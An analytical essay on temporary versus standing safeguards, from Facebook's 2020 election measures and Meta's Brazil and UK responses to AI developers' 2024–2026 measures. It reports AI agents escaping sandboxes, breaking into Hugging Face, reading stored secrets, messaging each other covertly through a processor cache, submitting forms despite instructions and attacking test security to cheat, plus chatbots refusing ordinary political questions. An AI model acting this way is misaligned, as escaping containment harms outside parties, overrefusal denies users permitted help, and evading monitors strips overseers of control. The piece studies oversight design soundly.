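Ciaran O'Connor, an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, called the rollback "entirely irresponsible" in Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. He thought keeping the measures might have prevented some of the extremism on January 6. Facebook replied that stricter controls before that day wouldn't have helped, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but nobody can test either claim now.

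Facebook's measures of incitement had fallen by early December, and on December 7 its security team assessed that the protests were "losing momentum." On December 19, Trump tweeted about a "big protest" in Washington on January 6 and told his supporters to be there. According to the January 6th Select Committee's investigators, the date had not been a major target before that tweet. Twitter's safety staff noticed an immediate change in tone, and the chat service Discord shut down a pro-Trump server within hours because its members had begun coordinating plans.

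The tweet came after Facebook had finished withdrawing the measures in the table, so the December decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. Facebook's failure to restore the measures over the next 18 days, when it had a new reason to do so, is much harder to defend. Fishman said his dangerous-organizations team began to see "really concerning" signals just after January 1. On January 5, he asked for a crisis coordination center for the following day. Riley reports that managers met and approved further emergency measures after rioters had entered the Capitol.

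Facebook had also made it harder for itself to tell whether the crisis was over. On December 2, it announced that it would split up the civic integrity team, which had designed the break-glass measures. Facebook had planned the reorganization for months, so it wasn't acting on a belief that the danger had passed. But the split dispersed the people who knew the measures best while Facebook was withdrawing them.

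### What the signals could detect

User reports, one of Rosen's signals, are a poor guide to groups like Stop the Steal. Ryan Beiermeister, who oversaw Facebook's work on abusive groups, wrote that most of the worrying groups had very low rates of user reports. Her team hypothesized that members agreed with one another and so had little reason to report each other's posts.

Staff also counted tens of millions of views on the most popular posts claiming the election was stolen, but only for "situational awareness," because no rule banned such claims. A company that counts rule violations to decide when a crisis begins or ends will miss dangers its rules don't cover.

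Facebook said it also used signals from law enforcement. But the House investigators found no significant evidence that officials had warned platforms about possible conflict on January 6, whereas officials and platforms had been in almost constant contact on Election Day. If Facebook took the lack of warnings as reassurance, it was relying on officials who had also missed the danger.

A fall in incitement can also mislead a company that measures it while the safeguards are on. If incitement had risen by 45 percent, the highest estimate for the days after the election, safeguards that reduced visible incitement by 31 percent would bring it back to its starting level, even if users kept writing incitement at the higher rate. The company would then mistake the safeguards' effect for the end of the crisis and withdraw the safeguards.

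A company can learn whether a crisis has ended by withdrawing a safeguard in steps, if each step lasts long enough for problems to appear. Facebook cut the extra weight for NEQ scores to 75 percent on December 1, 50 percent on December 3 and 25 percent on December 8, then ended it on December 10. Each step lasted two to five days.

On January 6, Facebook users reported posts for inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, Good Morning America found in the leaked documents. The increase was a clear sign that a crisis had begun, but the reports came in as the violence happened, when anyone could also see it on television.

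Some safeguards also take time to restart because staff have to write them for each crisis. Facebook's keyword demotion had targeted claims about voter fraud. In January, staff needed to catch a false claim that Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy troops inside the country. They decided that "he signed the Insurrection Act" was misinformation but that a prediction he would sign it was not. They also drew up a list of keyword exclusions, such as "MAGA losers," to spare posts that criticized the rioters. Facebook began demoting the Insurrection Act claim on January 12, six days after the attack.

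### Brazil and Britain

Meta has since built more formal procedures. It can designate a place a "temporary high-risk location," which activates extra rules, such as a ban on calls to bring weapons there. Its Crisis Policy Protocol, in use since 2022, sets out time-limited responses to different kinds of crisis. Meta can also open an operations center with specialists from across the company. Two episodes of political violence tested these procedures.

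In Brazil, the designation was in place on time. The Oversight Board's *Brazilian general's speech* (2023) reports that Meta's designation covered the whole country from September 1, 2022, to February 22, 2023. Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the presidential runoff on October 30, 2022, and many of his supporters called on the army to overturn the result. On January 8, 2023, some of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential offices.

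Meta still failed to enforce a rule that the designation had activated. On January 3, a Facebook user broke it by posting a video urging people to come to Brasília and "besiege" the three institutions. Four users reported the video a total of seven times, and seven reviewers, all fluent in Portuguese, left it up. Meta removed it on January 20, after the board had shortlisted the case. The company suggested that reviewers had mistaken the call to action for neutral comment because of missing punctuation, had received too many updates about high-risk events from different sources, or had missed the violation in the video.

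Timing was still part of the problem. Meta ran its election operations center at various points from September to November but had none open on January 3. By then, protesters had tried to break into the federal police headquarters and a man had attempted a bombing near Brasília's airport. The stricter rule remained in force, but the staff who might have noticed that reviewers weren't applying it were no longer in place.

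The board also learned that Meta had no metrics for the success of its election work beyond counts such as removals and clicks on labels. In its *Video of Brazilian General's Speech* (2023), Meta promised to improve its metrics and said it was looking at how it explains the deployment, monitoring and "sunsetting" of its measures.

Meta was late to designate Britain a high-risk location during the riots of 2024. On July 29, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport. Posts falsely described him as a Muslim asylum seeker, and riots broke out the next day and continued until August 7. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the designation lasted from August 6 to August 20, so it covered the last two of the nine days of rioting and the 13 days afterwards.

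The board considered three posts published before August 6. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Another showed a giant white man chasing Muslims and gave a time and place for a protest. The third showed four Muslim men, one waving a knife, running after a toddler. Meta's automated systems left all three up, and no person reviewed them until the board took the cases.

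An earlier designation might not have been enough. The call to attack mosques already broke Meta's year-round rules, and Meta's own staff still thought the two images were allowed when they reviewed them months later. The board argues that a prompt response would have brought in regional specialists, searches for particular hashtags and better guidance for reviewers. It seems plausible that these would have helped with posts like the call to attack mosques, but for the images Meta would also have had to interpret its rules differently.

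Fact-checking worked faster. It was a standing safeguard, so nobody had to declare a crisis before it could start. Meta told the board that fact-checkers had rated several posts that gave a false name for the attacker, and that it had labeled and demoted such posts within hours of their appearance. The board doesn't know what proportion of the false posts the fact-checkers reached, so the coverage may have been poor.

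The board wants Meta to adopt core criteria that activate the protocol automatically. Under the existing system, Meta has a list of conditions that may or may not lead to activation. In its June 2025 reply, Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), the company said it was still assessing the idea and had to balance speed with "principled framework activation." It also named some of the signals it checks before designating a crisis:

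- how far reports from users or regulators have increased
- whether its usual tools can monitor the content
- whether its usual processes can enforce the rules accurately and on time

These indicators mostly measure the strain on Meta's own systems. That fits Rosen's view that emergency measures substitute for overloaded reviewers, but a town can be close to a riot while reviewers are keeping up with their work.

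### What a late start costs

Suppose a safeguard has drawbacks worth *c* a day, counting lost engagement, suppressed speech and anything else the company cares about. It prevents harm worth *b* on an ordinary day and *b* + *h* on a crisis day. A temporary version runs for 60 days a year but starts five days late in each of two crises.

Both versions are on for those 60 days, so they differ only on the other 305. On each of these, the standing version has a net cost of *c* − *b*. But it also prevents *h* on the ten days when the temporary version should have been running and wasn't. The standing version is therefore better when

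305(*c* − *b*) < 10*h*

The table shows how large *h* must be, as a multiple of the daily cost *c*, for the standing version to be better.

| Everyday benefit | Starts 1 day late | Starts 5 days late | Starts 10 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152.5 | 30.5 | 15.3 |
| Half the daily cost | 76.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Nine-tenths of the daily cost | 15.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

If a safeguard's benefits on ordinary days are at least as large as its drawbacks, keeping it on permanently is better than using it only in crises, even if the company times every crisis perfectly. If it does nothing on ordinary days, a crisis day has to be extremely harmful to justify leaving it on all year. A five-day delay is not a pessimistic assumption, since Meta took a week to act in Britain and Facebook let 18 days pass between Trump's tweet and the attack.

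The late days matter less when harm is spread more evenly. Suppose the safeguard prevents five times as much harm on a crisis day as on an ordinary one, so that *h* = 4*b*. The standing version is then better only if *c* is less than about 1.13*b*, so the company should worry less about its timing and more about whether the safeguard is worth its cost on an ordinary day.

Missing a crisis altogether changes the result much more. If each crisis lasts 35 days and the company misses one of the two, the temporary version is off for 335 days, including 40 crisis days. The standing version is then better when *h* exceeds 8.4 times *c* − *b*, compared with 30.5 times before. False alarms also favor the standing version, because they keep the temporary one on for longer, but 60 days of them reduce the multiple only from 30.5 to 24.5.

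A company that prefers temporary safeguards should therefore be quick to use them. If *p* is the chance that a crisis is under way, switching the safeguard on is worthwhile when

*p* > (*c* − *b*) / *h*

If *h* is 20 times *c* − *b*, the temporary version is the better choice even though it starts five days late. But the company should switch it on whenever the chance of a crisis is above 5 percent. On July 30, 2024, rioters threw bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque in Britain. The chance of further violence was surely above 5 percent that evening, so a week's delay is hard to justify for any safeguard with a similar ratio.

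Whether a safeguard is worth leaving on will depend on the safeguard. Automatically removing content at low confidence suppresses a lot of speech, so its *c* is high, and leaving it on would be justified only if crises were very harmful or the company were very bad at telling when they begin and end. A cap on group invitations probably has a much lower *c*. The formula also leaves out the political damage from false alarms, which could make a company more reluctant to act the next time.

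### Who should declare a crisis

A platform can act within hours and has data that nobody else has. But it also loses engagement when it uses a safeguard, and politicians may punish it if the safeguard affects their supporters, so it has reasons to start late and stop early.

Unlike companies, governments have police intelligence and a public mandate, but an official who can declare a crisis can use that power against critics. Officials may also have reason not to declare one. In December 2020, the American president was the main source of the claims that Facebook's measures were meant to slow, so his administration would have been very unlikely to declare a crisis if the decision had been its alone.

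Article 36 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition *Art. 36 DSA*, lets the European Commission act in a crisis only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The Commission may then require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute to a serious threat and to take proportionate measures against it. The requirement can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

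The Act defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that can seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Examples in a recital reproduced by Hannes Snellman include armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention disputed elections. ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) asked the Commission to clarify how it would interpret a crisis and called for regular consultation with civil society during and after one. While the law was still being negotiated, *EU*, a joint statement led by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, expressed "serious concerns" about the crisis mechanism, which the Commission had proposed late and behind closed doors.

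Requiring two institutions to agree makes abuse less likely but slows the response. The British riots were over in nine days, and a regulator that had to wait for a formal recommendation could easily have acted too late. The mechanism is better suited to a war or a pandemic.

The fixed three-month term, however, would have suited both elections. Three months from Election Day 2020 would have lasted until February 3, 2021, past the Capitol attack and the inauguration. Three months from Brazil's runoff would have covered January 8. Nobody would have had to judge from falling numbers of reports that the danger was over. A company can set such a term before any election because it knows the dates of the vote and the transfer of power, but it can't do so for a riot that follows an unexpected crime.

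Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply whether or not there is a crisis. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks they pose at least once a year, including risks to elections and public security, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Those measures can include changes to ranking. A company that found in November that its ordinary ranking endangered an election would therefore have to address that risk in June as well. But Article 35 gives companies considerable choice of measures, so a platform could still argue that a well-prepared set of temporary safeguards meets this ongoing duty.

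## Temporary safeguards at AI developers

AI developers also tighten their settings temporarily. Since 2024 they have done so for elections, after harm to users, and after their own models broke into other organizations' computers. Some other safeguards depend on how dangerous a model's abilities are, and these stay on for as long as customers use the model.

### Limits for the 2024 elections

Google announced in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, would answer fewer questions about elections. It was preparing for the 2024 elections and cited "an abundance of caution." Gemini then declined many questions about candidates and parties and directed users to Google Search. Google tied the restrictions to scheduled elections, so it did not have to detect a crisis before imposing them, but it gave no end date.

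The limits remained in place after the elections. In March 2025, four months after the US vote, TechCrunch reported that Gemini still refused to answer political questions that rival chatbots answered, and sometimes would not name the sitting president and vice president. One reason may be that a confident wrong answer about a politician would embarrass Google even outside an election period, while a refusal does it little harm because the user can type the same question into its search engine.

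David Holz, who runs the image generator Midjourney, told users in February 2024 that the company was close to banning pictures of presidential candidates for the next 12 months. By March, the software was refusing requests for images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the Associated Press found. Blocking a name stops harmless cartoons along with forged photographs. The 12 months Holz described would have ended in early 2025, but it is unclear whether the block ended then.

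### ChatGPT and users in distress

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Over the following weeks, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower models that it considered more careful. On October 14, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health. He said this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems, and that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases because it had now mitigated the serious issues and had new tools.

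A day later, Altman added that OpenAI was not loosening any policies on mental health. Both statements can be true if ChatGPT becomes less cautious with most people and keeps its rules for people in crisis. But he didn't list the settings he meant, which made the change hard for outsiders to check.

The danger had not passed. Later that month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Altman's case for relaxing the restrictions therefore depends on how well the new tools can identify these users. If a classifier caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, only about one in nine flagged users would be at risk. That error rate is tolerable if flagged users get a gentler answer and a helpline number, but much less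 so if ChatGPT refuses to continue.

### OpenAI's training pauses

The internal cases of 2026 mostly involve models that were not yet available to the public. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It ran them without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents used a software flaw to escape and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

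OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had slowed model development because of the breach and early evidence about an upcoming model called Astra. The evidence indicated that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Astra was not involved in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on August 7 that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

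OpenAI shut down and reopened its riskiest work in stages. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each workload before restarting it. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

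That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experiments remained on hold. Neither post gives a score that would have ended the hold, but *Path to Astra* reports a relevant test, in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about other ways of escaping, because OpenAI had modeled the test on the July breach and had trained Astra to respect security restrictions.

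OpenAI also used the slowdown to build a safeguard that would stay on after training resumed. Before July, it monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

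Despite the new controls, a model in training escaped again on September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted. It exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. By then, OpenAI had replaced live internet access in training with an "offline world," a stored copy of web pages, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). The company paused frontier training again. The second escape did much less damage than the first, and OpenAI's own monitoring detected it.

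During this pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents found flaws in almost every connection OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging and authentication. They also found a way to send each other messages by manipulating a processor's cache. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI published its full account on October 23.

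OpenAI says that training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company gave no criteria. Outside checks have been limited. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

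In November, OpenAI added a central stop system called Control Room, which is meant to stay on permanently. A model needs the system's permission to produce an answer, and any task where it acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and make the decision, although the monitor can order a stop itself. If Control Room fails, models in frontier research cannot run until it recovers.

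### Anthropic's halts and delays

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, halted some of its work for similar reasons. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These models, too, were running without safeguards against hacking so that evaluators could test their abilities, and a misconfiguration had left an outside evaluator's test environment open to the internet. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's own tests.

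Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the response. The company stopped external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings where models practice tasks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. It asked outside evaluators to keep tests offline by default and to check the sandbox before every evaluation.

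By August 31, the internal and external evaluations were running again. Most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained off pending review, and others pending a better classifier. These conditions are more specific than those OpenAI gave for its large run.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had weakened its own pause commitment earlier in the year and said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. That is hard to reconcile with halting some of its training for weeks, unless "pause" means stopping a model's development altogether.

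Anthropic had also stopped work earlier in the year without any public incident. In April, it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month because flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could fix them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set "strict exit criteria" for each team. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer, but Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

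In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less severe. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that one model ran commands on a university's server and another submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. A police tip form containing invented information was also submitted, though the site flagged it as spam. Anthropic cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests, which is modest evidence of reliability because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

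On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents." He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

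techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its condition has been met. The blogger still believes that some postponement took place, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That supports the existence of the delay but says nothing about whether security will be good enough when it ends.

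The same post describes another rule Anthropic has adopted. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Each restriction is temporary, but the rule applies to every such model, so it takes effect without Anthropic having to notice a crisis first.

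### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Unlike an event trigger, which responds to something that has happened or is about to happen, a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. A model that could help an attacker in November will still be able to in June, so the original reason for the safeguard remains after news coverage declines.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. *Path to Astra* gives two ways of reaching Critical:

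- The model can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks from them, without human help.
- The model can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra its first Critical model on September 1.

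OpenAI based the second decision on tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also found that Astra could take control of a computer through a well-protected browser. OpenAI had begun applying stricter controls on August 7, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. Waiting for certainty would have left the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

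OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards for everyday use. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor also checks deployed models for unauthorized actions and can stop a task. OpenAI admits the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

These settings vary by user. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, its safety documentation for the model, OpenAI says that the model refuses a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Selected security professionals can use abilities that are unavailable in the ordinary version. A company can therefore reduce the burden on legitimate users without setting a date to remove the safeguards for everyone, but it has to identify correctly which users should face more restrictions and which should face fewer.

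Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known kinds of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Models at CB-1 still need safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 to block help with such weapons as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

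These safeguards can still be absent when they are needed. In both the Hugging Face breach and the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, the developer had deliberately run models without their hacking safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, Hugging Face was unprotected because those safeguards covered customers' use of the models but not that test.

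A company can also change the thresholds or what they require. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and plans to adjust them. It is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the new version will cover training as well as deployment, but the company both writes the rules and judges whether its models meet them.

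### Which safeguards rise only in periods of perceived risk

In every case below, the company itself decided when to start and stop the safeguard. The last column shows whether the safeguard fits the description "raised only in periods of perceived risk."

| Safeguard | Trigger | Stated condition for ending | Status in early December 2026, or last known | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's limits on election questions | 2024 elections | None | Still on in March 2025 | At first |
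| Midjourney's block on candidate images | 2024 US election | About 12 months, according to Holz | Unclear | Yes, as planned |
| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions | Harm to users | Serious issues mitigated, new tools ready | Relaxation announced October 2025 | Partly |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Hugging Face breach and evidence about Astra | Stronger security and evidence of alignment | Main pause over in two weeks, largest run back August 28 | Yes |
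| OpenAI's September training pause | Escape on September 20 | Stronger containment | Ended October 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI's offline training | Breach and later security work | Safeguards that justify wider access | On | Not yet clear |
| Anthropic's halt to external hacking evaluations | July incidents | New testing practices in place | Ended by August 31 | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments | July incidents | Manual review or better classifier | Mostly ended by August 31 | Yes |
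| Anthropic's offline internal evaluations | Cases disclosed in October | Safeguards shown to be reliable | No end announced | Not yet clear |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Higher safety standard for the next model | Satisfactory security by January | Under way | No |
| Astra's hacking safeguards | Critical capability | None while the ability remains | On, with adjustments planned | No |
| Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards | Dangerous capability | None while the ability remains | On for its strongest models | No |

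The training pauses are the clearest examples of temporary safeguards, but they are unusual because a company that intends to keep developing models has to end a pause eventually. The protections that apply afterwards are therefore important. In each case, part of the emergency response became a standing safeguard. OpenAI resumed training in August with wider monitoring and again in October with stronger containment. Anthropic's evaluators resumed with new restrictions on their tests.

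The two internet restrictions could end or become permanent. Each company says it will end its restriction when its safeguards are good enough, but neither has published a test for deciding when they are. Training offline is probably a substantial disadvantage for a company whose products browse the web, and OpenAI has tried to reduce that disadvantage by building its stored copy. If the copy works well, OpenAI will have less reason to reconnect its models.

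A company can also hold back one model and release another. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). By then, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories, but neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

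## Whether the lesson from platforms holds for AI

Like Facebook in 2020, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when their emergency measures would start and end. Someone who expects them to repeat Facebook's mistakes could argue as follows:

1. Safeguards cost a developer something for as long as they are on.
2. The people who bear that cost also decide when the risk is high enough to justify it.
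3. They recognize the warning signs late.
4. A safeguard that waits for their decision will therefore tend to be off when it is first needed.

The conclusion applies only to safeguards that stay off until someone turns them on. A safeguard that is always on can still fail, but not because someone was slow to notice a crisis.

### What AI safeguards cost

Anthropic has published the most precise figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tests software that screens conversations with the company's Claude models for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that checks every exchange with a simple probe and uses a larger classifier as a second stage. OpenAI's figure is for monitoring its own models during training and testing.

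| Safeguard | Refusals | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2025 | Up 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations | 23.7% over the unprotected model |
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | 0.05% of all queries | 3.5%, measured relative to the previous system |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | No figure given | About 20% of the computation monitored |

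The 2025 increase amounts to 19 conversations in the sample. It isn't directly comparable with the 2026 figure, which is based on single queries and counts all refusals rather than an increase. Both figures include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on how many legitimate requests the classifiers blocked. The two figures for Anthropic's added computation can't be compared either, because they have different baselines.

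The 20 percent of extra compute that OpenAI uses for monitoring is a lot for a company short of chips. With the same hardware, it can do only 83 percent (1/1.2) as much work as it could without monitoring. OpenAI also monitors every customer task in which its Astra model uses tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost."

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges limits on Astra's hacking abilities will stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. This may be the biggest drawback of the limits, but nobody has published an estimate of how many weaknesses will stay open as a result.

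The best objection to this premise is that better engineering can remove much of the burden a safeguard places on a company. Facebook lost engagement even when a demotion was correct, because many people wanted to read the false story. When an AI model correctly refuses to help someone attack a hospital, the developer loses only a customer it doesn't want. A perfect classifier would still have reduced visits to Facebook, but it would cost an AI developer little beyond the computation. The objection works well for classifiers that screen customers' requests, but not for a training pause, which delays the company however accurate its software is.

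### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. All of them answer to a company that earns money by releasing models. Facebook's arrangement in 2020 was similar, except that its public policy staff also had a say.

The law now limits this discretion somewhat. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and it presumably remains free to change those.

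A stronger objection is that AI developers suffer more of the harm themselves than platforms do. During the same weeks in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Capitol riot, by contrast, did not damage Facebook's servers. A developer therefore has a direct interest in containing its own agents, even without a regulator watching. It has less of a direct interest in stopping customers who misuse its models, since the victims are usually others.

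### The days before discovery

The breach of Hugging Face shows with unusual precision how late a company can be. These dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Artifactory is a service that supplied software packages to the agents' isolated test environment.

| Date | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | 55 |
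| June 27 | A security tool reports agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | 23 |
| July 5 | Staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | 15 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in Artifactory | 12 |
| July 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 9 |
| July 13 | The main intrusion ends | 7 |
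| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked | 4 |
| July 19 | A security tool reports unusual activity inside OpenAI | 1 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | 0 |

OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers and seven days after the intrusion ended. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. When Hugging Face replied that the credentials had already been revoked, they realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

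Even then, OpenAI found out partly by luck. The July 19 alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that attack had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation.

OpenAI's nine days are not necessarily an improvement on the 18 days Facebook let pass between Trump's tweet about January 6 and the attack on the Capitol, because the agents worked much faster than a political movement. They went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Facebook could still have done something useful a week after the tweet, but a developer that turned on a safeguard a day after the agents' first command would have been too late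 to prevent most of the intrusion.

The timeline can also count against the premise. The warning signs came early, 55 days before OpenAI understood what had happened, and its staff misjudged them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* likewise dates the behavior behind the breach to May. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it says the leaders in charge of incidents didn't understand the importance of the agents' messages in early July. A company can fix that kind of failure with better reporting and clearer orders, but it can't make the warning signs of a riot appear earlier.

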